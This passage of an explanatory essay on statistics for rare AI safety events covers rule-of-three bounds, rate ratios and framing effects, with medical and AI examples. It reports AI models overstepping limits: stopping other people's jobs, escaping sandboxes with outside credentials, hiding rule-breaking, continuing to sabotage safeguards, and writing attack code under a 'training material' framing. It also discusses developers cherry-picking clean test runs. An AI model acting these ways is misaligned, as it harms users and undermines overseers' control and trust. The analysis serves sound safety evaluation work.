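where $r$ is the event rate, $E$ the exposure and $s$ the average severity, in whatever unit suits the harm. If an unauthorised action by version A costs \$100 to put right on average, A does \$300,000 of damage a month. If B works with wider permissions and its average action costs \$500, B does \$3 million. Total harm has risen tenfold because the rate ratio of 0.1 is multiplied by 20 times the use and 5 times the severity.

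The average severity is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a few extreme events can dominate it. If 1 in 10,000 of B's unauthorised actions costs \$10 million, those actions alone add \$1,000 to the average and bring the monthly damage to about \$9 million. The test of version B produced only three unauthorised actions, so the chance that it included one this costly is 0.03%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview makes a similar argument. It describes the model as the best-aligned the company had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but says the model probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The card compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients may be in greater danger overall because they hire the guide for harder climbs and follow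 the guide to more dangerous places.

The card gives three reasons why capability adds risk. When a more capable model acts badly, it can do more harm. It often solves problems in ways ordinary users find hard to follow, so casual oversight catches less. And because it usually works well, people give it more freedom and watch it less closely. Anthropic had done this itself, using Mythos Preview broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than it gave earlier models. So exposure and severity may rise partly because the rate fell, and an analyst can't assume they will stay constant as the rate falls.

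The evidence for this argument is a set of cases, not a measurement of total harm. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job and it stopped every similar job on the system, including other people's. The company's tests of the model's inclinations all suggested lower risk than with Claude Opus 4.6, but the incidents occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated audits struggled to imitate. Anthropic therefore measured the lower rate in different settings from those where the severe incidents occurred. The argument also doesn't imply that greater harm is inevitable, since a developer can restrict what a capable agent can access.

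Anthropic's overall judgement later moved in the same direction. It rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. The reason was greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, not a higher measured rate of misbehaviour.

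### How the choice of measure changes judgement

Experiments in medicine show that people respond differently to the same effect when researchers express it differently. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, pooled 35 studies with 83 comparisons. The results below are standardised mean differences, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means the first format scored higher.

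| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative v absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction v number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction v number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means that the average person shown the relative reduction was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those shown the absolute one. People understood the two formats about equally well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The review found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers, so expertise didn't help. The number needed to treat was the least understood format, which is a reason not to report it alone, even though it is useful for weighing costs.

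None of the comparisons measured what people went on to do, and Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality. They were also unsure whether relative reductions help people make decisions that fit their own values. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, ran a randomised trial on decisions about taking statins and favoured natural frequencies, which are plain counts out of a fixed number. For the coding agent, that would be "3 in 10,000 episodes instead of 30 in 10,000". No study in the Cochrane review concerned AI, but I expect a buyer reading a system card to respond much as a doctor does when reading about a drug.

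Writers can also exploit the effect by giving a drug's benefits in relative terms, so that they look large, and its side effects in absolute terms, so that they look small, in the same paper. The Center for Health Journalism calls this mismatched framing. Advertisers have an obvious reason to prefer relative figures for benefits. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals*, a systematic review, includes a study of 174 advertisements, of which 13 gave a relative risk reduction and none gave an absolute one.

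The Mythos Preview card also mixes relative and absolute measures. Its key findings include a fall of "more than half" in behaviours related to deception, compared with Opus 4.6. For early versions that broke rules and then tried to hide it, the card gives a rate of under 0.001% of interactions. The mix isn't consistently flattering, because the card also reports that the model was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue sabotaging its safeguards when a conversation began with the sabotage already under way. But readers can't put these figures on one scale. Even a rate just under 0.001% would mean almost 200 cover-ups in 20 million interactions.

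The British contraceptive pill scare is a well-known case of harm from a relative figure. In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned 190,000 doctors, pharmacists and public health directors, as well as the press, that third-generation pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots compared with second-generation ones. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier et al., 2007) reports that about 1 in 7,000 women had a clot on the older pills and about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. The relative increase was 100% and the absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points.

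Many women stopped taking the pill. Abortions in England and Wales had been declining but then rose, with an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in the following year and about as many additional births. Other causes may account for part of that change. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the newer pills did, so a woman who stopped taking them and became pregnant increased the risk she was trying to avoid.

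### What relative measures are good for

Developers should report relative reductions as well as absolute differences, because relative reductions often carry over better from one population to another. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of episodes in a test designed to tempt it and 0.01% of episodes in ordinary use, and a new version cuts the test rate to 1%. The absolute reduction of 9 percentage points can't apply to ordinary use, because the rate there is only 0.01% to begin with. The rate ratio of 0.1 could apply, and would give a new rate of 0.001%. Doctors do something similar when they multiply a patient's own risk by the risk ratio from a trial.

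This works only if the improvement is about the same for every kind of event, or if the mix of events stays the same. An overall relative reduction is an average of the reductions in each category, weighted by each category's share of the baseline events. For example, Pogorelec reports that in early testing Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those were the only two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. For a customer whose blocks were mostly in biology, the reduction would be closer to 40%.

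Some doctors defend relative measures on different grounds. *Relative risk rather than absolute risk reduction should be preferred*, a commentary in the medical journal *Gut*, argues that relative figures are better for making people aware of prevention. The Cochrane results support the premise that relative figures persuade people. Persuasiveness is a reasonable consideration in a health campaign whose organisers already know that the action is worthwhile. It is a much weaker argument for using relative figures in a safety claim, because the buyer or regulator is still trying to find out whether the improvement is worthwhile and the developer has a commercial interest in the answer.

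Stang and Rothman report that the British drug industry association's code forbids companies to mention a relative risk without the absolute risk, but allows the absolute risk on its own. Giving only the absolute risk works better for common illnesses than for rare catastrophes, where it can make a tenfold improvement look negligible. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends giving both relative and absolute figures. Of the trial abstracts from 2015 to 2021 that gave an effect measure for a yes-or-no outcome, only 2.7% gave both.

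### Two headlines from one sandbox test

In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

| Mythos 5.2 compared with | Rate ratio | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction (percentage points) | Scenarios per event avoided |
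|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.08 | 92% | 35.9 | about 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.94 | 6% | 0.2 | 500 |

Pogorelec's headline has "less sandbox-breaking behavior", and Kovacs (2026) uses similar terms in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Both are clearly right if the comparison is with Mythos 5. If the comparison is with Opus 5.5, "about as much sandbox-breaking behavior" would have been equally accurate, especially as a gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance. Giving absolute rates doesn't resolve this, because the choice of comparator changes the absolute reduction even more than the relative one.

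Mythos 5.1 came out between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and in September it made no attempts to cross the boundary on a different set of sandbox tasks. Much of the fall from 39% may therefore have happened before Mythos 5.2, but determining how much would require Mythos 5.1's rate on the same scenarios.

The comparator also determines how much extra use would cancel the improvement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces lower prices and output up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models, both of which probably increase use. If the sandbox rates applied to ordinary use, which they almost certainly don't, use would have to grow more than twelvefold before the total number of events exceeded Mythos 5's, but only by 7% before it exceeded Opus 5.5's.

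## Zero observed events and the rule of three

A test that finds no events gives an observed rate of 0% and a relative reduction of 100% against any baseline, regardless of the test's length. The observed rate is 0% after 10 episodes without an event and after 10,000, although the longer test is much stronger evidence. Under the rule of three, if no events occur in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about $3/n$, which falls as the test gets longer.

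### Two derivations

Suppose the company tests a version C of its coding agent on 3,000 episodes and sees no unauthorised actions. If the true rate is $p$, the binomial probability that all $n$ episodes are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the rate at which a completely clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996.$$

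When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $np \approx 2.996$ and $p \approx 3/n$. For version C, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

The Poisson model gives the same answer more directly. The chance of no events when $\mu$ are expected is $e^{-\mu}$, and setting this to 0.05 gives $\mu = 2.996$. The 95% upper bound on the expected number of events is therefore about 3, however long the exposure. If a driverless car has covered 6 million miles without a collision, the bound is about 3 collisions per 6 million miles, or 1 per 2 million.

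The binomial equation also has an exact solution, $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

| Clean trials | $3/n$ | Exact bound | Excess of $3/n$ over the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 16% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.50% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.994% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | 0.2% |

The rule of three always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula, which makes it conservative. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 trials. For smaller samples, the exact formula is easy enough to use.

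For other confidence levels, the 3 becomes $-\ln\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error. A 99% upper bound is about $4.61/n$, or 0.15% for version C. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is about $3.69/n$, or 0.12%. After zero events, the lower limit is zero, so the 2.5% error allotted to it is unused and a one-sided bound makes more sense.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to work out how many patients a study needs. Up to 31% of patients who receive initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin may lose some hearing permanently. If 7 patients take an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, a researcher can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough only because 31% is a high rate.

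### Where the rule comes from

The usual reference for the rule of three is a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatal accident. The rule is a little older. In a 1981 note on confidence intervals after no successes, Louis warned that a diagnostic test with no false negatives so far could inspire unreasonable optimism. Carter and Woolson trace the "rule of 3" to another 1981 paper, by Lewis, on how many patients are needed to monitor a drug after it goes on sale.

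All of these are special cases of the exact limits that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that no other popular frequentist method gives $3/n$. The Wilson method, for instance, gives a two-sided 95% interval with an upper limit of about $3.84/n$.

Eypasch and colleagues presented the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for the new keyhole operations. They applied it to well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. One report described the keyhole method as "the method of choice" for appendicitis, which Eypasch and colleagues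 thought premature or even irresponsible based on a single study.

### How people misread the bound

The bound is not an estimate of the rate. The test is consistent with a true rate for version C of 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 unauthorised actions in a million episodes, or with a rate a thousand times lower. An agent with a true rate of 0.03%, the rate observed for version B, would complete 3,000 episodes without an unauthorised action 41% of the time. A higher bound also doesn't indicate a more dangerous agent. The surgeons with a bound of 12% had reported fewer operations than those with a bound of 0.4%, and may have been just as careful.

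*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, tested whether an agent working through several kinds of interface damaged other customers' services. It found no such damage with any interface. Its method uses the rule of three to decide how many runs a study needs, but this was a pilot with 20, 6 or 4 runs per interface, depending on the experiment. The exact 95% upper bounds on the rate of damage are 14%, 39% and 53% respectively, so 4 clean runs don't rule out an agent that does damage half the time. Better evidence comes from Bracciale and colleagues' explanation that the network isolated customers from one another, so the agent's mistakes couldn't spread.

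The 3 in the rule of three is a limit on the expected number of events in a future test of the same size. The actual number varies around the expected number, and Tuyl and colleagues point out that some people mistakenly treat 3 as a limit on the actual number too. If version C's true rate were at the bound, another 3,000 episodes would produce more than 3 events 35% of the time. Starting from a uniform prior and averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives a 94% probability of 3 events or fewer and a 97% probability of 4 or fewer, so a 95% limit on the actual number would be 4.

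The rule also applies only to zero events. Lew (2023), in *Is Rule of Three inappropriate in some cases?*, discourages clinicians from using $3/n$ as a default even after complications have occurred. For version B, which had 3 events in 10,000 episodes, $3/n$ equals the observed rate of 3 per 10,000, while the upper bound is 7.8 per 10,000. Even one event moves the one-sided bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. The point estimate changes far more in relative terms. *First time seeing a rare event* notes that it rises from 0 to $1/n$, an infinite relative increase.

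How a developer obtained a clean run can affect whether the $3/n$ bound is reliable. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* simulated an inspector who checks products until the first defect and then applies $3/n$ to the clean run before it. The bound was above the true defect rate about 95% of the time, and over 99% of the time when the inspector stopped halfway to the first defect. But the bound becomes unreliable when a developer chooses among several runs. Suppose a developer tests 20 batches of 300 episodes with an agent whose true event rate is just over 1%. Each batch has nearly a 5% chance of being clean, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one is. If the developer reports only that batch, the claim that the rate is "below 1%" is false.

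### Intervals that shrink to nothing

Two common ways of calculating an interval fail when there are no events. One is the normal approximation, the two-standard-error shortcut that gave version B a lower limit below zero. Its standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, so when $\hat p$ is zero the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in an emergency-medicine journal, warns that the usual approximate methods cannot be applied here and that researchers often report no interval.

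The bootstrap fails for a different reason. It draws new samples at random from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of those samples as the interval. If every observed result is zero, every new sample is all zeros too, so the interval has zero width no matter how many samples are drawn.

Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, ran into this problem in a case where they could calculate the right answer. They built artificial tool-use tasks and tested them with simple programs whose weaknesses they knew. One program carried out eight operations in random order. In one kind of task, four particular operations had to come before the other four. There are 70 ways to choose which four operations come first and only one of them works, so the program's chance of success is 1 in 70, or 1.43%. (The event here is a success, but the arithmetic is the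 same as for a failure.)

In 256 runs the program never succeeded, although about 3.7 successes were expected. The chance of seeing none was $(69/70)^{256}$, or 2.5%. Anand and colleagues calculated their bootstrap interval for the average over four versions of the task. The program always succeeded in the one version where the order didn't matter, and never in the other three. All 2,000 bootstrap samples therefore averaged exactly 25%, and the interval ran from 25.00% to 25.00%. Its zero width suggested perfect precision, but it excluded the true average of 25.37%.

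For the 256 runs alone, a Wilson interval extends to 1.48% and so includes the true rate, but Anand and colleagues added this interval only after seeing the zeros. The rule of three gives 1.17%, which is below the true rate. A 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, and this result had a probability of 2.5%, so the miss does not show a flaw in the rule. A developer normally cannot tell whether its own clean test was lucky.

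### What a prior changes

If an analyst treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before the test, the 95% Bayesian upper bound after $n$ clean trials is $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, or about $3/(n+1)$. This equals the ordinary bound for $n+1$ clean trials. For 10 trials, the Bayesian bound is 23.8% instead of 25.9%, and for 3,000 the difference is negligible.

This agreement depends on the choice of prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent, used to make organs visible on scans, is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three and a uniform prior both give an upper bound of about 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when an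 analyst claims no prior knowledge, puts more weight near 0% and 100% and gives a bound of only about 1.1%. Other priors in the same family give bounds arbitrarily close to zero.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they know. A uniform prior gives a 50% probability to a reaction rate above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior in which the new contrast agent's expected reaction rate is 0.15%, the same as the old one's, and the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound under this prior is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

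Most of that improvement comes from the prior, not the patients. The curve that Winkler and colleagues fit to those two judgements also implies, before any patient is tested, a probability of about two-thirds that the rate is below 1 in a million. A radiologist could sincerely accept both judgements and still reject that implication. In an extreme case, an analyst gives even odds to the event being impossible and spreads the other half of the probability evenly over all rates. After 3,000 trials without an event, the analyst would be 99.97% sure that the event was impossible. A developer that reports a Bayesian bound after zero events therefore needs to report the prior too, and preferably the bound under a uniform prior.

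Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound in a later calculation as if it were the rate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate were 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had the disorder would be under 2%. With their best estimate of 1 in 14,000, it was about 5%. The supposedly cautious upper bound made the disorder look less likely, because a positive result is weaker evidence when false positives are more common. Similarly, if a company used $3/n$ as the false-alarm rate for a monitor that had never raised a false alarm, it would take the monitor's first warning less seriously than it should.

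### Claude Opus 4.5 and the 150 malicious requests

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, includes a typical result with zero observed events. Anthropic gave the model coding tools and 150 malicious coding requests that its usage policy prohibits, with no additional safeguards. The model refused all 150, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/150, or 2%, on its rate of failing to refuse.

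That bound applies to requests drawn the same way as the 150, with the same tools and grading. It also assumes that the 150 are roughly a random sample of such requests, but evaluators usually write or select their test cases. Anthropic described the test as saturated, meaning too easy to be informative, and said it was working on harder cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had also refused every request.

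The 2% failure rate did not hold in two similar tests reported in the card. Anthropic ran 49 other malicious prompts 10 times each in Claude Code, its coding product, and the model refused 77.8% of the time, a failure rate of about 22%. In a third test, with 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, it refused 88.4%, a failure rate of about 12%. Adding instructions and a reminder to check files for malicious content raised the Claude Code refusal rate to 97.35%. Anthropic uses these measures in the product, so 22% isn't the failure rate its users would see either.

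A later audit put the model under more pressure. In conversations of up to 30 turns, an automated auditor tried to make the model break particular rules in the constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Of 204 conversations with Opus 4.5, 9 contained confirmed violations. In one, the auditor presented its request as training material, and the model wrote about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems.

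The audit is consistent with the 2% bound. The auditor was searching for failures and could change its approach after each reply, while the 150 requests were fixed in advance. Most of the rules it tested had nothing to do with malicious code. Even a failure on a request just like the original 150 would have been compatible with a rate of up to 2%. But the audit does contradict the stronger claim that Opus 4.5 never helps with malicious code, which a reader might infer from "100% refusal".

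### Many categories, each with zero events

Safety tests often cover many kinds of harm. Suppose the company sorts unauthorised actions into 20 categories, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company, and tests each category on its own set of 300 episodes.

If all 20 tests are clean, the company can apply the ordinary bound of 1% to every category at once. If the worst category had a true rate above 1%, its test would have had less than a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of all 20 being clean would also have been below 5%. The company could also pool the tests, and no events in 6,000 episodes gives a bound of 0.05% on the average rate across the categories. But that average could mean a rate of 1% in one category and zero in the other 19, so the pooled figure would mislead a customer whose work falls mostly in that category.

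A problem arises when some categories have events and the company highlights those that don't, because it is then choosing which bound to report after seeing the data. Suppose the true rate is just over 1% in all 20 categories. As with the 20 batches, there is about a 64% chance that at least one category has no events, and reporting a rate "below 1%" for that category would be wrong.

The Bonferroni adjustment deals with this by dividing the permitted error among all the categories. With $M$ categories and a total error of $\alpha$, the bound for every category without events becomes

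$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}.$$

For 20 categories and a 5% error rate, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.99, so the bound for 300 episodes rises from 1% to 2%. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of categories, so even with 1,000 categories it would be 3.3%.

Adjusting only for the categories with no observed events fails because those categories were chosen using the data, as Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. In the example, exactly one category has no events about 38% of the time. Adjusting for one category leaves the bound unchanged, so the company would report a false bound of 1% in about 38% of such tests, rather than the intended 5%.

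Colombi and colleagues study the highest true rate among the categories that have not yet appeared in a test. One of their improved bounds replaces $M$ with an effective number of categories, in which each category counts for less the more often it appears. For a test of 300 trials, a category that appeared in half of them would count as about 0.02 of a category, and one that appeared in 1% of them as 0.94. This bound is useful in ecology or genetics, where many species or mutations are common. In a safety test almost every category is rare, so the gain over Bonferroni would be small. Colombi and colleagues also prove that no method that works for all possible rates can do fundamentally better than $\ln(K/\alpha)/n$, where $K$ is the number of empty categories.

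Nobody can list every way an agent might misbehave, so $M$ may be unknown or unlimited. Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful bound can then depend on the number of trials alone, because with enough categories, some will go unobserved by chance even if each is fairly common. Their alternative bound uses the observed counts and requires the average number of categories appearing in a trial to be finite. A developer whose test found no unauthorised actions can use the simpler, ordinary $3/n$ bound, provided that it defined the event beforehand as any unauthorised action. This bound covers every kind of unauthorised action, including kinds nobody thought to list, as long as the grader would have recognised them.

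## Comparing two rare event rates

Version A took 30 unauthorised actions and version B took 3, a 90% reduction. Both counts are subject to chance, so the reduction needs its own interval. The exact method for calculating it converts the two rates into a single count, so we start with intervals for one count.

### Intervals for one small count

The plus-or-minus shortcut that gave version B a lower limit below zero is called the Wald interval. Its more serious fault is that it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. When a test by chance shows too few events, the formula underestimates how much the count varies, so the interval is both too low and too narrow. Suppose B's true rate is 3 per 10,000. A test of 10,000 episodes with 1 event gives an upper limit of 2.96 per 10,000, just below the true rate, and a test with no events gives an interval of zero width. One of these two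 results occurs in 20% of such tests. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, and nearly all its misses make the agent look too safe.

| Method | 95% interval for B, per 10,000 | How often the method covers a true rate of 3 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.4 to 6.4 | 80% |
| Jeffreys | 0.8 to 8.0 | 92% |
| Wilson | 1.0 to 8.8 | 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6 to 8.8 | 99% |
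| Exact Poisson | 0.6 to 8.8 | 99% |

The Wilson interval contains every true rate for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard errors of the expected count, with the standard error calculated from that rate. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian credible interval whose prior in effect adds half an event and half a clean trial to the data. The exact Poisson interval applies the Clopper–Pearson idea to the Poisson model, so it suits exposure measured in miles or hours. For a driverless car with 3 collisions in 6 million miles, this interval runs from 0.10 to 1.46 collisions per million miles.

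No interval method covers the true rate exactly 95% of the time, because counts are whole numbers. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, recommend Clopper–Pearson to anyone who insists that coverage never falls below the stated level. Clopper–Pearson intervals are often wider than necessary, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They simulated small tests of language models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, and found that 95% Wald intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

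Clopper–Pearson seems the better choice for an upper bound in a safety claim, since understating the rate is usually the worse mistake. Some methods work well as two-sided intervals only because their errors at the two ends offset each other. After zero events, for example, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about $2.7/n$, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is about $3/n$. If the true rate is just above the Wilson bound, that bound will be too low nearly 7% of the time, instead of at most 5%. For describing a rate in a table, Wilson is a sensible default, and Jeffreys is reasonable if the reader can accept coverage that is right only on average.

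### An exact interval for the rate ratio

Suppose the old version has $a$ events and the new one has $b$, and that both counts follow the Poisson model with expected values $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. Write $N = a + b$ for the total. The probability of seeing this pair of counts is the product of two Poisson probabilities, which we can rearrange as

$$\frac{e^{-\mu_A}\mu_A^{a}}{a!}\cdot\frac{e^{-\mu_B}\mu_B^{b}}{b!} \;=\; \frac{e^{-(\mu_A+\mu_B)}(\mu_A+\mu_B)^{N}}{N!}\cdot\binom{N}{b}\pi^{b}(1-\pi)^{a}, \qquad \pi=\frac{\mu_B}{\mu_A+\mu_B}.$$

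The first factor on the right is the probability of getting $N$ events in total. The second is the binomial probability that $b$ of those $N$ events belong to the new version, and only this factor depends on the ratio of the two rates. We can therefore treat $N$ as fixed, which statisticians call conditioning on the total, and find a Clopper–Pearson interval for $\pi$. Each limit then converts to a rate ratio $R$ by

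$$R = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{E_A}{E_B},$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the exposures. Cousins and colleagues trace the idea to a test that Przyborowski and Wilenski published in 1940.

Versions A and B had equal exposure and 33 events between them, 3 of them in B. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 out of 33 is 1.9% to 24.3%. Dividing each limit p by 1 − p gives the ratio of B's rate to A's, which ranges from 0.020 to 0.32, a relative reduction of 68% to 98%. B clearly has the lower rate, since two equally risky versions would split 33 events this unevenly only about once or twice in a million tests. But the size of the reduction is uncertain, and reporting only "90% fewer" omits that uncertainty.

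Cousins and colleagues found that a variant called mid-P, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, has very good average coverage for rate ratios. Here it gives a slightly narrower range of 70.5% to 97.6%.

The precision depends mainly on the number of events. All three rows below show a 90% reduction on equal exposures.

| Events in old version | Events in new version | 95% interval for the reduction |
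|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30% to 99.8% |
| 30 | 3 | 68% to 98% |
| 300 | 30 | 85% to 93% |

The main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine had enough events to support a precise claim. According to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the equally large placebo group fell ill, a reduction of 95% with an interval of 90.3% to 97.6%. The exact method gives an interval of roughly 30% to 70% for GPT-6 Astra's "53% fewer" flags in OpenAI's simulation with past coding tasks. This interval does not account for any errors by the monitor.

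An absolute reduction needs an interval too. Newcombe's 1998 method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as better than Wald but harder to implement, starts from the Wilson interval for each version. For the lower limit, it takes the distance from A's estimate down to A's lower limit and the distance from B's estimate up to B's upper limit, squares both, adds them, takes the square root and subtracts the result from the observed reduction. A matching calculation gives the upper limit. The observed reduction here is 27 per 10,000 episodes, with an interval of about 16 to 40. Relative to its estimate, this interval is much narrower than the one for the rate ratio, because the absolute reduction depends mostly on A's larger count.

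### When the new version has no events

If version B had produced no events in its 10,000 episodes, the ratio would still have had an upper bound, despite an observed reduction of 100%. All $N$ events would belong to the old version, which has probability $(1-\pi)^N$. Setting this to 5% and converting to a rate ratio gives

$$R_{\text{upper}} = \left(20^{1/N} - 1\right)\frac{E_A}{E_B}.$$

When the exposures are equal and $N$ is large, this is about $3/N$, the rule of three with the old version's events in place of trials.

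| Events in old version (none in new) | One-sided 95% upper bound on the rate ratio | Reduction shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | none |
| 5 | 0.82 | at least 18% |
| 10 | 0.35 | at least 65% |
| 30 | 0.105 | at least 89% |
| 100 | 0.030 | at least 97% |

A result of 0 events against 2 is very weak evidence that the new version is safer. If the two versions were equally risky, each event would be equally likely to occur in either one, so both would occur in the old version a quarter of the time. At this confidence level, the new version's rate could be as much as 3.5 times the old one's. With equal exposures and no events in the new version, the old version needs at least 5 events to show any improvement, and 32 to show a 90% reduction. If the company had tested the new version on only 1,000 episodes and the old one on 10,000, even 0 events against 30 would give an upper bound of 1.05 on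 the ratio of the new rate to the old, which doesn't quite rule out equal rates.

Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, compared methods for medical trials in which one group has no events. For 0 of 20 patients against 2 of 20, most of the upper limits on the relative risk fell between 1.8 and 5.3, so the choice of method mattered a great deal. For 0 of 200 against 20 of 200, most fell between 0.15 and 0.37, all of which indicate a large benefit. They conclude that researchers should always report an interval, because a fall from 10% to 0% is stronger evidence than a fall from 10% to 1% in a study of the same size.

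A common way to avoid dividing by zero is to add 0.5 to each count. With 0 events against 2, the ratio becomes 0.5 to 2.5, an 80% reduction that depends partly on the added 0.5s. Adding 1 instead would give 67%. The adjustment can also make strong evidence look weaker. With 0 events against 30, the usual approximate interval with 0.5 added gives a reduction of at least 73%, while the exact two-sided interval gives at least 87%.

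The worst case is when neither version has any events and the tests differ in length. With 1,000 episodes for the new version and 10,000 for the old, adding 0.5 to both counts makes the new version look ten times as dangerous. Cousins and colleagues point out that we can learn nothing about the ratio from two zero counts, so the only sensible interval runs from zero to infinity.

### How many trials a comparison needs

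The power of a comparison is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a stated size. If the true rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the usual approximation for the number of trials per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives the 3,679 prompts per version that Kaur calculates. A two-sided test, which can also detect a rise, needs about 4,670.

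When events are rare, detecting a halving of the event rate takes about $37/p_A$ trials per version, where $p_A$ is the old version's rate. The old version should therefore produce about 37 events, whatever its rate. If that rate is 0.01%, each version needs about 370,000 trials. Smaller improvements take more trials to detect at the same baseline rate. To detect the difference between the sandbox rates of 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic would need about 96,000 scenarios per model.

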